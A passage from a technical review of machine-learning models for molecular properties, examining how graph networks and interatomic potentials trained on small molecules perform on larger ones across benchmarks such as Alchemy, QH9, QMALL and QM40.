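| ChebyNet | Bond or no bond | 0.1636 | 0.2598 | 59% |

(MPNN is the message-passing design of Gilmer and colleagues, and GCN is the graph convolutional network. The other names are variants from the same period.)

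The order of the networks barely changes between the baseline and the size split. The best network is the same on both, and only GIN and GGNN swap places. Their baseline scores were 0.0004 apart, which is too little to rank them. The gaps between networks do change, however. ChebyNet trails the plain MPNN by 0.028 on the baseline and by 0.079 on the size split. Networks given only the presence of bonds lose 47% to 59%, while those also given bond types, but not distances, lose 31% to 43%. These networks differ in other ways too, so the bond types may not be the cause.

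The rise also depends on the property. Chen and colleagues did not name the properties in their prediction contest on the size split, but four of the 12 have errors that match to within a few thousandths for every network. These are almost certainly the four versions of a molecule's total energy, which differ only in how they account for temperature. For these four, the GCN's error grows to 2.6 times its baseline value, from 0.0431 to 0.1129. For another property, it grows by only 21%. The best network's error rises by 28% to 67%, depending on the property, and again rises most for the four energies. These energies are a third of the properties, so they strongly affect the average in the table. The GCN's average rise would be smaller if the dataset listed total energy only once.

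Total energy is extensive, so the readout may be partly responsible. Seven of the nine networks use set2set, which takes weighted averages of the node vectors and so has the same weakness as a mean readout. But the GGNN uses a different readout, and its error on the same four properties still rises by 74%.

One flaw in the size split is that the training set includes 5,840 molecules with more than ten heavy atoms, about 6% of its total. The validation and test sets contain only molecules with 11 or 12 heavy atoms, so every Alchemy molecule with 13 or 14 went into training. The networks were therefore trained on some molecules larger than any in the test set, and a strict division would probably have produced larger rises.

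The other flaw is that Chen and colleagues computed the means and standard deviations for the rescaling from all 119,487 molecules, including the test molecules. This leaks two numbers per property into training, but no individual labels. It probably helped the networks little, and it usefully keeps the unit of error the same in both columns. A cleaner procedure would compute the scale from the training molecules and convert the errors back to physical units before comparing them.

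### QH9: a lower error on larger molecules

In QH9, the task is to predict the Hamiltonian that the DFT loop arrives at, and one diagonalisation then gives the orbitals and their energies. The standard score is the mean absolute error over the entries of the matrix. For a molecule with *n* basis functions, reference matrix *H* and predicted matrix *Ĥ*, it is

$$\mathrm{MAE}_H = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\sum_{\nu=1}^{n}\left|\hat H_{\mu\nu}-H_{\mu\nu}\right|$$

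and the published figure is the average of this over the test molecules. The usual unit is the microhartree (μHa), about 27 millionths of an electronvolt.

*Machine Learning Hamiltonians are Accurate Energy-Force Predictors* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists errors on both splits for nine networks, from QHNet, the benchmark's original baseline, to the paper's own QHFlow2. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for the random split and the second for the size split. Orbital similarity measures how well the predicted orbitals match the reference ones, with 100% for a perfect match.

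| Network | Matrix error (μHa) | Gap error (μHa) | Total energy error (meV) | Orbital similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QHNet, no starting guess | 77.7 → 69.7 | 17,823 → 25,370 | 435 → 427 | 94.8 → 93.0 |
| QHNet | 46.0 → 38.1 | 2,968 → 1,360 | 36.9 → 13.2 | 98.3 → 97.8 |
| QHFlow | 23.0 → 20.0 | 554 → 396 | 2.37 → 8.78 | 99.5 → 99.0 |
| QHFlow2, smallest | 16.3 → 12.5 | 411 → 200 | 1.42 → 0.97 | 99.6 → 99.4 |
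| QHFlow2, largest | 4.6 → 4.1 | 88 → 106 | 0.21 → 0.20 | 99.8 → 99.7 |

All nine networks have a lower matrix error on the size split, by 5% to 27%. Sun and colleagues found the same for the three networks they tested. Taken at face value, these results mean that the networks are more accurate on molecules larger than any they were trained on.

### What averaging over entries does

The number of matrix entries, *n*², grows with the square of the molecule's size. Most of the additional entries link basis functions on atoms that are far apart. These entries are close to zero, so a network can predict nearly zero for them with little error. In one QH9 molecule with the formula C₇H₁₀O, Sun and colleagues found a median magnitude of 0.030 hartree for entries within one atom, 0.0091 hartree for atoms about 2 to 3 ångströms apart, and 0.000019 hartree for atoms more than about 5 ångströms apart.

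Suppose, as a simplification, that all atoms have the same number of basis functions, and that the error is 100 μHa on entries that link an atom to itself or to its eight nearest neighbours and zero on all others. In a 17-atom molecule, 9 of every 17 entries carry an error, so the average error is 53 μHa. In a 23-atom molecule, 9 of every 23 do, and the average is 39 μHa. The average is 26% lower in the larger molecule, although the network is equally accurate on nearby entries in both. Its error on those entries would have to be more than 35% higher in the larger molecule for the average to be worse than in the smaller one.

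The entries within a single atom are the largest in the matrix, and the networks Sun and colleagues tested made their largest errors on them. These entries make up a smaller share of the matrix as a molecule gains atoms. With 14 basis functions per heavy atom and five per hydrogen, a molecule with nine heavy atoms and eight hydrogens has 1,964 such entries out of 27,556, or 7.1%. With the same heavy atoms and 14 hydrogens, the share is 5.5%.

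For a network named WANet, the error on the same-atom entries rises from 51 μHa on the random split to 79 μHa on the size split. The error on the other entries falls from 38 to 32 μHa, and because these are far more numerous, the overall error falls from 40.1 to 37.1 μHa. Sun and colleagues showed that the higher same-atom error on large molecules is avoidable by continuing to train the same network on the same small molecules with an additional loss term, which reduced that error to about 48 μHa.

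Whether the error rises at all depends on what one divides by. Sun and colleagues measured 77.6 μHa for QHNet on the random split and 73.5 μHa on the size split. With the median matrix dimensions, 171 for the whole dataset and 196 for the larger molecules, this means:

- per matrix entry, the error falls by 5%;
- per atom, it falls by about 3%;
- per molecule, summed over all entries, it rises by about 25%.

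None of these is wrong, but a single number per entry cannot support the claim that a network works well on larger molecules. Quantities derived from the matrix are a better guide because chemists would use them.

### Orbital energies and the choice of loss

The derived quantities do not all change in the same direction. Orbital similarity drops slightly for every network in the table. The error in the HOMO–LUMO gap rises for the weakest and strongest networks and falls for the three in between. QHFlow's total energy error almost quadruples, while its matrix and gap errors fall.

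Part of this is probably chance in training. Kim and colleagues report that the gap error of QHNet without a starting guess rises by 42% on the size split. The QHNet that Sun and colleagues tested has almost the same matrix error as theirs on the random split, but its gap error falls by more than half on the size split, from 9,632 to 4,522 μHa. Neither group repeated the size-split comparison with several training runs, which would show how much such figures vary.

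The training loss is another reason. It treats all matrix entries alike, but the gap depends on only two orbital energies and is sensitive to particular combinations of entries. When Sun and colleagues trained their QHNet for another 30,000 steps with its original loss, the matrix error on the size split fell by 3.6%, but the gap error rose by 246%. They also added a term that compares, at sampled points in space, how much electron density lies below each of a series of energies. This reduced the gap error on the larger molecules by two-thirds, from 4,522 to 1,506 μHa, although the training set still contained no molecule with more than 20 atoms.

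Sun and colleagues also tested an older loss that checks the predicted matrix against the reference orbitals. It lowered QHNet's gap error by 39% on the random split but raised it by 25% on the size split. Choosing the loss by the random split alone would have made this network worse on larger molecules. The older loss helped the other two networks on both splits. Alchemy's stable ranking of networks therefore does not extend to every training choice.

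### Training on the larger molecules as well

Neither Alchemy's size split nor QH9's includes a network trained on large molecules and tested on other large molecules, so we can't tell from them how much of the error remains when the training data cover the test sizes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Self-Consistency Training for Density-Functional-Theory Hamiltonian Prediction*. They divided QH9 into QH9-small (at most 20 atoms per molecule) and QH9-large (more than 20). They trained QHNet on 94,001 small molecules and tested it on 6,830 large ones, then fine-tuned it on 18,000 other large molecules and tested it again.

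They fine-tuned in two ways. One used the DFT labels of the large molecules. The other, self-consistency training, needs no labels and relies on the fact that the DFT loop stops when the matrix reproduces itself:

1. The network predicts a matrix for a molecule.
2. A program diagonalises the matrix and fills the lowest orbitals with electrons.
3. The program builds a new matrix from those orbitals, as one round of DFT would.
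4. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two matrices.

| Fine-tuning on large molecules | Matrix error (μHa) | Orbital similarity (%) | HOMO error (μHa) | Gap error (μHa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 95.7 | 779 | 12,203 |
| With DFT labels | 62.1 | 96.9 | 577 | 6,138 |
| Self-consistency, no labels | 65.7 | 97.3 | 566 | 1,317 |

Fine-tuning with labels for large molecules reduces the matrix error by only 11%, so most of that error has little to do with the absence of large molecules from the original training set. The gap error halves. The drop in error is only a rough estimate of the transfer gap, the additional error on large inputs that comes from training only on small ones, because the fine-tuned network also received up to 200,000 further training steps, which may account for part of the improvement. Fine-tuning with labels also started from a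 network already trained on small molecules, so it differs from training on large molecules alone.

Self-consistency training leaves a larger matrix error than fine-tuning with labels for the right sizes, but a gap error almost five times smaller. Fine-tuning with those labels therefore leaves about 44% of the gap error that self-consistency training removes, which agrees with what Sun and colleagues found about the loss. Zhang and colleagues set aside no test set of small molecules, so we can't tell from their figures whether the original network did worse on large molecules than on small ones.

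They also tested molecules larger than any in QH9. After training on nearly the whole dataset, their network had a matrix error of 29 μHa on QH9 validation molecules. On 500 structures each of two other molecules, with 42 and 56 atoms, the error was 238 and 398 μHa, and the orbital similarity fell to 52% and 20%. At these sizes the growing number of near-zero entries no longer hides the failure. They computed the new labels with the same DFT variant and basis functions as QH9. But the new structures come from simulations of moving molecules, while the QH9 training structures are at rest, so size is not the only difference here either.

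### What else changes with size

In QH9, the size split is largely a division by hydrogen content. No molecule has more than nine heavy atoms, so a test molecule, with at least 23 atoms, must have at least 14 hydrogens. A training molecule with nine heavy atoms has at most 11. Hydrogen content reflects bonding. In a molecule of nine carbon atoms, every ring and every double bond removes two hydrogens from the maximum of 20, and a triple bond removes four. Such a molecule with eight hydrogens therefore has six rings and double bonds in total, counting a triple bond as two, while one with 14 hydrogens has only three. Double bonds, particularly when they alternate with single ones, tend to narrow the HOMO–LUMO gap. This fits the rise in the median gap from 6.43 electronvolts in the training set to 8.10 in the test set.

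The test set therefore has a different range of answers as well as larger molecules. A model that always predicted the training median would be 1.67 electronvolts below the test median. The shift could also make the test easier in some respects, since molecules with fewer double bonds may have simpler electronic structures. The published comparisons can't separate these effects from the effect of size.

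Alchemy's division by heavy atoms avoids the hydrogen problem, but the larger molecules can still differ from the smaller ones in their elements, rings and functional groups. These differences can raise errors by themselves. In *3DReact*, van Gerwen, Briling and colleagues (2023) predicted the energy barriers of chemical reactions with random splits and with scaffold splits. A scaffold split keeps all examples with the same molecular framework of rings and connecting chains in the same set. From random to scaffold splits, the error rose from 4.93 to 7.8 kilocalories per mole on one dataset, from 2.39 to 2.79 on another and from 0.33 to 0.44 on a third. These increases of 17% to 58% are about as large as those on Alchemy's size split, although the test reactions were not selected for size. The results are averages over ten random divisions of each kind, and on the first dataset the standard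 deviation between divisions was 0.18 for random splits and 0.7 for scaffold splits. A fixed size split has no such measure of spread, because there is only one way to put the largest molecules in the test set.

A size split can also be mild compared with other tests on the same kind of data. QH9 has a companion set with 100 distorted shapes of each of 999 molecules, and Sun and colleagues used it to test networks on new shapes and on new molecules. These are WANet's errors:

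| Test | Different molecules in training | Matrix error (μHa) | Gap error (μHa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 104,664 | 40.1 | 1,684 |
| Size split | 104,001 | 37.1 | 1,055 |
| New shapes of known molecules | 999 | 41.0 | 1,126 |
| New molecules | 799 | 127.5 | 24,126 |

Distorted shapes alone cause little difficulty. But when the training set contains only 799 different molecules, the error on new ones is more than three times as high as on the size split, and the gap error is 23 times as high. QH9's size split leaves about 104,000 different molecules in training, including most of the combinations of neighbouring atoms possible in small organic molecules. A network can do well on this split because the larger molecules consist mostly of pieces that also appear in training. This matches Yehudai and colleagues' theorem, which applies only if the large graphs contain local patterns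 that the small ones lack.

Training on large molecules and testing on small ones would help show whether errors come from the increase in size or from the test molecules being unfamiliar. If this network did as badly as one trained on small molecules and tested on large ones, the difference between the two groups would matter more than whether the test molecules were larger or smaller. Both training sets would need the same number of molecules, which in QH9 means discarding most of the small ones, since only 26,830 molecules have more than 20 atoms.

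For a foundation model, dividing the labelled data by size may not keep large molecules out of training. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Suiren-1.0 Technical Report*, pretrained a network with 1.8 billion parameters on 70 million molecular structures with DFT energies and forces, introducing the smaller molecules first. They then transferred what it had learned to a lighter network for predicting other properties, and released a benchmark named MoleHB for such models. If a researcher fine-tunes such a model on small molecules and tests it on large ones, the pretraining data may already have included molecules of the test sizes. The test would then show whether the link between structure and the new property holds at larger sizes, but not whether the network can represent structures larger than any it was trained on.

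## Training on QM9 and testing on larger molecules from another dataset

QM9 molecules have at most nine heavy atoms, so a test on larger molecules needs a second dataset. A high error may then come from the change of dataset as well as from size. Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Takamoto tried to address this problem with QMALL, a 2022 benchmark that trains networks on QM9 and tests them on Alchemy molecules with 10 to 12 heavy atoms. For some properties, the most accurate networks on QM9 were the least accurate on the larger molecules.

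### How QMALL matches the two datasets

The procedure has five steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Alchemy molecules into groups with nine, ten, 11 and 12 heavy atoms. They left out charged molecules and any with sulfur or chlorine, since QM9 has none of these.
2. They recomputed the 12 properties with Gaussian, the program behind the QM9 labels. Alchemy's own labels came from another program, PySCF, with the same DFT variant and basis functions.
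3. For each property and each group, they fitted a straight line (a factor and a constant) to remove the remaining systematic difference, using 500 data points per dataset.
4. They trained five networks on QM9.
5. For each network, they kept the version with the lowest error on the QM9 test set and ran it on the groups with ten, 11 and 12 heavy atoms.

Step 5 uses the QM9 test set to make a choice, so the QM9 scores are slightly too good. This bias is tiny compared with the differences that follow.

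### Leaders on QM9 that fail on larger molecules

The five networks range from SchNet, published in 2017, to the equivariant transformer of 2022. The table gives their mean absolute errors for two properties. Polarisability, given here in cubic bohr, measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons.

| Network | HOMO, QM9 (meV) | HOMO, 10 heavy atoms | HOMO, 12 heavy atoms | Polarisability, QM9 | Polarisability, 10 heavy atoms | Polarisability, 12 heavy atoms |
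|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | 41 | 78 | 124 | 0.235 | 0.302 | 0.644 |
| MEGNet | 43 | 72 | 132 | 0.081 | 0.290 | 0.770 |
| EGNN | 29 | 57 | 100 | 0.071 | 7.395 | 21.710 |
| DimeNet++ | 24.6 | 681 | 2,070 | 0.044 | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| Equivariant transformer | 23.2 | 211 | 1,023 | 0.044 | 0.242 | 0.416 |

For the HOMO energy, the two most accurate networks on QM9 are the two least accurate on molecules with 12 heavy atoms. DimeNet++ has an error of 24.6 meV on QM9, compared with 41 meV for SchNet, but at 12 heavy atoms its error is 2,070 meV and SchNet's is 124 meV. Most HOMO energies in QM9 are within about 1 eV of their average, −6.5 eV, so a network that always predicted −6.5 eV would probably do better than DimeNet++ at 12 heavy atoms. For polarisability, EGNN's error is less than a third of SchNet's on QM9 but more than 30 times SchNet's at 12 heavy atoms.

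Some other properties show no such reversal. The equivariant transformer has the lowest error at every size for the dipole moment and the LUMO energy, as does DimeNet++ for polarisability. For the HOMO–LUMO gap, DimeNet++ has the lowest error on QM9, EGNN at 10 and 11 heavy atoms, and MEGNet at 12. Choosing a network by its QM9 score may therefore work well for one property and very badly for another.

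The large errors grow by a nearly constant amount with each additional heavy atom. DimeNet++ misses the HOMO energy by 681, 1,366 and 2,070 meV at 10, 11 and 12 heavy atoms, an increase of about 690 meV per atom. A sum readout would be expected to produce this pattern on an intensive property, because a network that spreads −6.5 eV over nine heavy atoms adds another −0.72 eV for a tenth.

The same arithmetic may explain why no network's LUMO predictions collapse in this way, which Zhang and colleagues noticed but did not explain. LUMO energies in QM9 average only about 0.3 electronvolts, so the share of one heavy atom is around 0.03 electronvolts, and adding it a few times too often changes the prediction little. DimeNet++ has the same readout for both orbitals, and its LUMO error at 12 heavy atoms is 112 meV.

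### Changing only the readout

Zhang and colleagues tested the role of the readout directly by retraining three of the networks to predict the HOMO energy with sum, mean and maximum readouts. They tested all versions on molecules with 12 heavy atoms.

Changing DimeNet++'s readout from a sum to a mean or maximum raises its error on QM9 only slightly. Over five training runs, the error is 25.04 ± 0.42 meV with the sum, 25.53 ± 0.51 with the mean and 28.06 ± 0.84 with the maximum. The difference between the sum and the mean is about as large as the variation between runs. Someone choosing the readout by its QM9 error would pick the sum, but at 12 heavy atoms the error is 2,070 meV with the sum and between 77 and 81 with the mean or maximum. Those lower errors are also below that of any other network in the benchmark.

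The same change does not fix the equivariant transformer, whose error exceeds 1,000 meV with all three readouts. Having more atoms does not by itself make a mean readout wrong, so the outputs being averaged must have shifted, and the fault lies earlier in the network. For EGNN, all three readouts give errors between 100 and 115 meV, and the sum performs best, contrary to the usual advice for an intensive property. A sum can work if the network has learned to shrink each atom's contribution as the molecule grows, and QM9 contains enough different molecule sizes to make that possible.

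*GNN’s can extrapolate for some properties, but there’s a trick* describes the reverse of the DimeNet++ result. A graph network with a mean readout fails to extrapolate when predicting molecular weight, which is an extensive property. Replacing the mean with a sum divided by a fixed constant restores good predictions. Matching the readout to the property is therefore a sensible first step, but the equivariant transformer's results show that it isn't always enough.

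Some of the errors are regular enough to correct afterwards. Adding a constant would remove much of the HOMO error of DimeNet++ with the sum readout. But the constant differs for each number of heavy atoms, so finding it requires labelled molecules of every size of interest, which the researcher lacks. A linear correction improves EGNN's predictions of the spatial extent of the electrons but may not improve those of DimeNet++. EGNN's polarisability error also has a regular pattern, and changing its readout does not remove it.

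### The jump in energy error at ten heavy atoms

The total energies behave differently. For the internal energy, one of the four versions of total energy in the data, SchNet's error rises from 19 meV on QM9 to 213 at ten heavy atoms, but only to 220 at 11 and 236 at 12. Over the same sizes, DimeNet++'s error goes from 6 to 203, 209 and 234 meV, the equivariant transformer's from 6 to 205, 212 and 232, and MEGNet's from 13 to 232, 264 and 322. Only EGNN's error keeps rising steeply, from 11 meV on QM9 to 5,764 at ten heavy atoms and 18,275 at 12.

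Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the networks extrapolate poorly. This is surely right for EGNN, but size is a doubtful explanation for the other four. The first additional heavy atom raises their error by around 200 meV, but for three of them the second adds only six or seven meV. The four networks also differ threefold in accuracy on QM9 but have almost the same error on the larger molecules. A discrepancy in the test data could explain this, because it would affect all four alike.

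In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues control for part of this. They found 1,706 molecules with nine heavy atoms that occur in both the QM9 test set and Alchemy, and ran the equivariant transformer on both versions of each. The two datasets sometimes contain different stable shapes of the same molecule. The first two columns of figures below come from this control and the others from the main benchmark, all in meV.

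| Property | 9 heavy atoms, QM9 version | 9 heavy atoms, Alchemy version | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMO energy | 20 | 34 | 51 | 71 | 94 |
| HOMO energy | 27 | 36 | 211 | 593 | 1,023 |
| Internal energy | 10 | 28 | 205 | 212 | 232 |

Changing the dataset but not the size of the molecules almost triples the internal-energy error, from 9.7 to 27.6 meV. Anyone who compared QM9 directly with the larger Alchemy molecules would attribute this increase to size. After controlling for the change of dataset, the LUMO error still seems to depend on size, since it rises by about 20 meV with each heavy atom. The HOMO error also keeps growing with size long after the change of dataset. The 178 meV jump in the internal-energy error between nine and ten heavy atoms remains unexplained.

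Different molecular shapes account for only 18 meV of the rise, so the linear correction in step 3 may explain more of it. Zhang and colleagues list its coefficients for ten, 11 and 12 heavy atoms, but none for nine, so the control does not appear to test that step. If they are in electronvolts, the constant for the internal energy is −5.59 at ten heavy atoms, −6.13 at 11 and −6.52 at 12. The correction also multiplies the energy by about 1.00018, which changes a total of more than 10,000 electronvolts by around two more. If the labels already matched those of QM9, the correction would be close to zero. Chen and colleagues attributed all discrepancies between Alchemy and QM9 to differences in the optimised shapes, but a different stable shape cannot explain five electronvolts, which is more than it takes to break a carbon–hydrogen bond.

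Fitting a straight line can remove the average difference between two sets of energies, but not a difference that varies with a molecule's composition, such as its number of hydrogens. If the correction is wrong by only 3% for a typical molecule, the labels are off by about 200 meV, which is the size of the jump. Most of the jump therefore more likely comes from a leftover difference between the datasets than from molecule size. Computing the labels for molecules with ten heavy atoms exactly as for QM9, with no fitted line, would show which explanation is right.

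A discrepancy of this kind would also hide how good the networks are. Independent errors add roughly as squares, so a network that is truly wrong by 60 meV would score

$$\sqrt{200^2 + 60^2} \approx 209 \text{ meV}$$

and one that is wrong by 30 meV would score 202. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DimeNet++ overtakes the equivariant transformer on the energies, but at ten heavy atoms the internal-energy errors are 203 and 205 meV, which is too close to support a ranking. The HOMO results don't have this problem, because the errors there exceed any plausible discrepancy in the labels and one change of readout removes most of them.

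### Potentials on molecules with up to 37 heavy atoms

QMALL only covers molecules with up to 12 heavy atoms, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not suit anyone interested in much larger ones. In *Learning Electron Density with Virtual Atoms for Transferable Atomistic Representations*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an interatomic potential on QM9x, a version of QM9 with recomputed energies and forces. They then tested it on molecules with 10 to 37 heavy atoms from another dataset, QM40. They used only molecules made of elements found in QM9, and recomputed their labels at the same nominal level of theory as the training labels.

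They compared two versions of the potential. One learned to predict only energies and forces, while the other also learned to predict the electron density at points around the molecule, using the same internal network. Both were trained on the same number of energy and force examples, but the second needed more computation.

| Heavy atoms | Energy error per atom, without density (meV) | With density | Force error, without density (eV/Å) | With density |
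|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–16 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 17–22 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| 23–27 | 11.8 | 9.2 | 0.082 | 0.042 |
| 28–37 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 0.597 | 0.055 |

The two versions perform almost equally up to 22 heavy atoms, but in the largest group the plain potential's force error is 11 times the other's. A test that ended at 12 heavy atoms, like QMALL, would not have shown this difference. A few very bad predictions probably account for much of the gap, since the root-mean-square force error, which gives more weight to large errors, reaches 7.9 eV/Å for the plain potential. Liu and colleagues compare only one trained network of each kind, so another training run might fail at a different size.

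An energy error of 9.7 meV per atom amounts to about 240 meV for a molecule of 25 atoms, and both versions start from nearly the same level in the smallest group. As in QMALL, it is unclear how much of this error comes from the change of dataset. Testing on QM40 molecules with nine or fewer heavy atoms, labelled in the same way, would show this, but the test set contains none.

*DeepHartree* (2026), which replaces the DFT loop with a single pass, reports an error of similar size. Its network, trained on QM9, has an average error of 9.4 meV per atom on 1,000 molecules with 30 to 106 atoms from the OE62 dataset. The separate parts of the energy have larger errors, which partly cancel in the total. They may not cancel to the same degree for other kinds of molecules.

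### Letting a quantum calculation do part of the work

The best results on larger molecules come from methods that include some quantum chemistry for every new molecule. Ward, Blaiszik and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Accurate Atomization Energies of Organic Molecules*, wanted energies at the level of G4MP2, a method more accurate and more expensive than ordinary DFT. Their models learn only the difference between a DFT energy and the G4MP2 energy:

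$$E_{\text{G4MP2}} \approx E_{\text{B3LYP}} + f(\text{molecule})$$

The average error was 0.005 electronvolts for molecules with fewer than nine heavy atoms and 0.012 for a small set with 10 to 14. The error more than doubles but stays well below chemical accuracy, the usual target of one kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 electronvolts. It stays this low because the DFT calculation already accounts for most of the growth in energy with molecular size, so the model has to extrapolate only a correction.

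JCESR, a US research centre for energy storage, reports a similar result for 191 molecules with 10 to 14 heavy atoms. The best method, which also learns a correction, came within about 0.4 kilocalories per mole of the G4MP2 energies. The 191 molecules have accurately measured heats of formation, so they are probably common compounds with familiar structures. The energies of less common molecules could be harder to predict.

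Models that take only the structure as input did worse over a comparable range of sizes. *FCHL revisited* (2019) trained two of them on molecules with up to seven heavy atoms and tested them on molecules with 13. With 1,000 training examples, the errors were 2.7 and 2.2 kilocalories per mole, and neither model reached chemical accuracy even with all the available training data. A method that takes its inputs from a quantum calculation on each molecule needed only 100 to 200 examples to do as well. But that calculation has to be run for every new molecule, so a correction that starts with a DFT energy doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid running DFT on large molecules.

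Eberhard and colleagues built networks that predict either the Hamiltonian or the electron density. Constructing the DFT matrix once then gives the energy, whereas a full calculation constructs it in every round of the loop. They trained the networks on QM9 molecules with at most 20 atoms and tested them on 1,000 molecules from QM40. One program computed all the labels with the same settings, which rules out the kind of mismatch suspected in QMALL.

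A Hamiltonian network trained with the usual loss on matrix entries had an average energy error of 0.11 electronvolts on QM9 and 28 on QM40. The basis functions of neighbouring atoms overlap, so matrix errors of the same size can have very different effects on the energy. Eberhard and colleagues converted the matrix errors to a set of functions that do not overlap, which reduced the energy error on QM40 to 0.10 electronvolts. They then stopped penalising errors that leave the electron density unchanged, such as a common shift of all orbital energies. The resulting method, ROCKET, had an energy error of 0.0003 electronvolts on QM9 and 0.018 on QM40. The ratio of the two errors is a poor measure of success by itself, because the error rose about 70-fold but was still less than half the threshold for chemical accuracy.

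### Choosing a design on small molecules

The experiments of Eberhard and colleagues also show a larger reversal than any in QMALL. With the usual loss, the Hamiltonian network had an energy error of 0.003 electronvolts on QM9 at the learning rate that worked best there, and 0.11 at a lower rate. On QM40, the errors were 251 electronvolts at the first rate and 28 at the lower one. Each figure comes from one training run, and both networks are useless on QM40, but the order is clear. Eberhard and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by choosing the learning rates on 75 molecules from QM40. The results of that comparison therefore show what networks trained on small molecules can do when a few labelled large ones are available for choosing settings.

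Two versions of GROOT, a method that predicts electron density, differ greatly in accuracy only on molecules larger than those in QM40. One version has half the energy error of the other on QM9, but on QM40 their results overlap across training runs. On molecules with up to about 650 electrons from another dataset, QMugs, the version that was better on QM9 has an average error of 716 electronvolts, while the other has an average error of one. Running another round of DFT on each predicted density and checking whether it gives the same density back would have caught the failures. This check rejects 69% and 62% of the two versions' predictions, and the remaining predictions have average errors of 0.23 and 0.28 electronvolts.

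In these tests, the training molecules are always small. A developer may also try out ideas on a small dataset before training the final network on a large one. In *GemNet-OC*, Gasteiger, Shuaibi and colleagues (2022) tested whether conclusions from small datasets also hold on a large one. Their large dataset, OC20, has 134 million structures of small molecules on catalyst surfaces, covering 56 elements and averaging 73 atoms per structure. They varied 18 components and settings of one network and trained the variants on OC20, six subsets of it, a dataset of colliding molecules, and simulations of a single aspirin molecule.

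Several design choices had opposite effects on different datasets. Networks use a set of functions to represent the distance between two atoms. Bessel functions did substantially better than Gaussian functions on datasets with few chemical elements, but worse on the full OC20 dataset. Some components that helped slightly or made no difference elsewhere made results much worse on the colliding molecules. A few choices had consistent effects, including interactions that involve four atoms at once. Gasteiger and colleagues trained the baseline five times on each dataset but each variant only once, so small differences between variants mean little.

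One subset isolates size as far as possible by including only structures with at most 30 atoms (25 on average) while keeping 55 of the 56 elements. The ranking of the variants on this subset agreed less well with the ranking on all of OC20 than the ranking on a random subset of two million structures did. Size may not be the only cause, because the restriction also leaves only 4 million of the 134 million structures and may change which catalysts are included. But the random subset is even smaller, so the number of structures cannot be the main reason for the poorer agreement. The agreement also broke down with only 200,000 random structures.

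The choice of test examples affected the error even when size did not increase. On a subset with one catalyst element and at most 30 atoms, the force error was 3.2 meV/Å for new moments from the training simulations, 16.0 for separate simulations and 99.1 for molecules absent from training. For developers who can train on large structures, Gasteiger and colleagues recommend testing ideas on a random sample of the large dataset, which keeps its mix of sizes and elements. In five such samples of two million structures, the baseline's force error varied by only 0.9%.

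## Controlled experiments that lengthen a molecule and change little else

Larger test molecules taken from another dataset usually differ from the training molecules in chemistry as well as size. Researchers can avoid most of the chemical difference by generating the molecules themselves, for example by adding carbon atoms to a plain chain. In such experiments, many interatomic potentials still predict forces well on chains twice as long as those in training. Their errors often rise much more on molecules within the training size range that contain an arrangement of atoms absent from the training data.

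### Why a potential might carry over

Most interatomic potentials express the total energy as a sum with one term per atom:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon(S_i)$$

Here *S*ᵢ denotes the elements and relative positions of all atoms within a cutoff distance of atom *i*, often 5 or 6 ångströms. The same function *ε* applies to every atom. In message-passing networks, each round extends the reach by the cutoff distance, so two rounds with a 5-ångström cutoff reach up to 10 ångströms.

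Suppose that every atom in a long molecule has surroundings like those of some training atom, and that the model's energy term for each atom is accurate to within *δ*. The error in the total energy of *N* atoms is then at most *Nδ*, so the error per atom is at most *δ*, whatever the molecule's size. For plain graphs, the *d*-patterns of Yehudai and colleagues are the mathematical counterpart of these surroundings. The assumption that each term is accurate may fail, because DFT supplies only the total energy, and a network can divide that total among the atoms in a way that works for the training molecules but fails on others.

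Some physical effects also reach beyond any short cutoff. Two unit charges 20 ångströms apart in a vacuum have an interaction energy of 0.72 electronvolts, which is left out of a sum of terms that each depend only on atoms within 5 ångströms. In conjugated molecules, where single and double bonds alternate, electrons spread along the chain, so a change at one end can affect the other.

### Two systems that do not interact

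The simplest way to enlarge a system without changing any atom's surroundings is to place a second system far away. A potential is size-consistent if its energy for two non-interacting systems equals the sum of its energies for each alone. Checking this requires no DFT calculation. *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025) applies the check to foundation models, using an aluminium slab and a nickel slab 100 ångströms apart. Most of the models pass, but the UMA models and one ORB model deviate from the sum by a large amount.

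A potential can pass a size-consistency test and still be inaccurate. One that sums terms with short cutoffs passes automatically, but would predict no interaction between two ions 20 ångströms apart. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) therefore distinguishes between size consistency that follows from a model's design and the correct treatment of long-range physics.

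Some properties are not sums. One example is excitation energy, the energy needed to raise a molecule from its ground state to a higher electronic state. If two molecules are far apart, the excitations of the pair are those of one molecule together with those of the other. The table compares three readouts on an invented example, with values in electronvolts, for two molecules with the same number of atoms.

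| Excitation | Molecule A | Molecule B | Correct for the pair | Sum readout | Mean readout | Minimum readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 6.5 | 6 |

The minimum readout gets the lowest excitation right but misses the second, and the other two readouts get both wrong. *Toward universal excited-state machine-learned potentials* (Friederich, 2026) replaces the readout with a matrix. Its network, LEH-MACE, predicts one diagonal entry per atom and a coupling for each pair of atoms within 5 ångströms, and the eigenvalues of the matrix are the excitation energies. When two molecules are far apart, the matrix splits into two blocks, and its eigenvalues are exactly those of the two blocks.

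Friederich tested the models on 20 pairs of molecules at distances from 2.5 to 15 ångströms. LEH-MACE had an average error of 0.18 electronvolts on the single molecules and about 0.16 on the pairs. A network with a softened minimum readout did almost as well on single molecules, at 0.19, but its error on pairs was 0.55. When Friederich ran that network on the two molecules separately and merged the two lists of excitations, the error fell to 0.15. The single-molecule predictions were therefore good enough, and the readout alone caused the failure on pairs.

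### Alkanes of seven to 13 carbons

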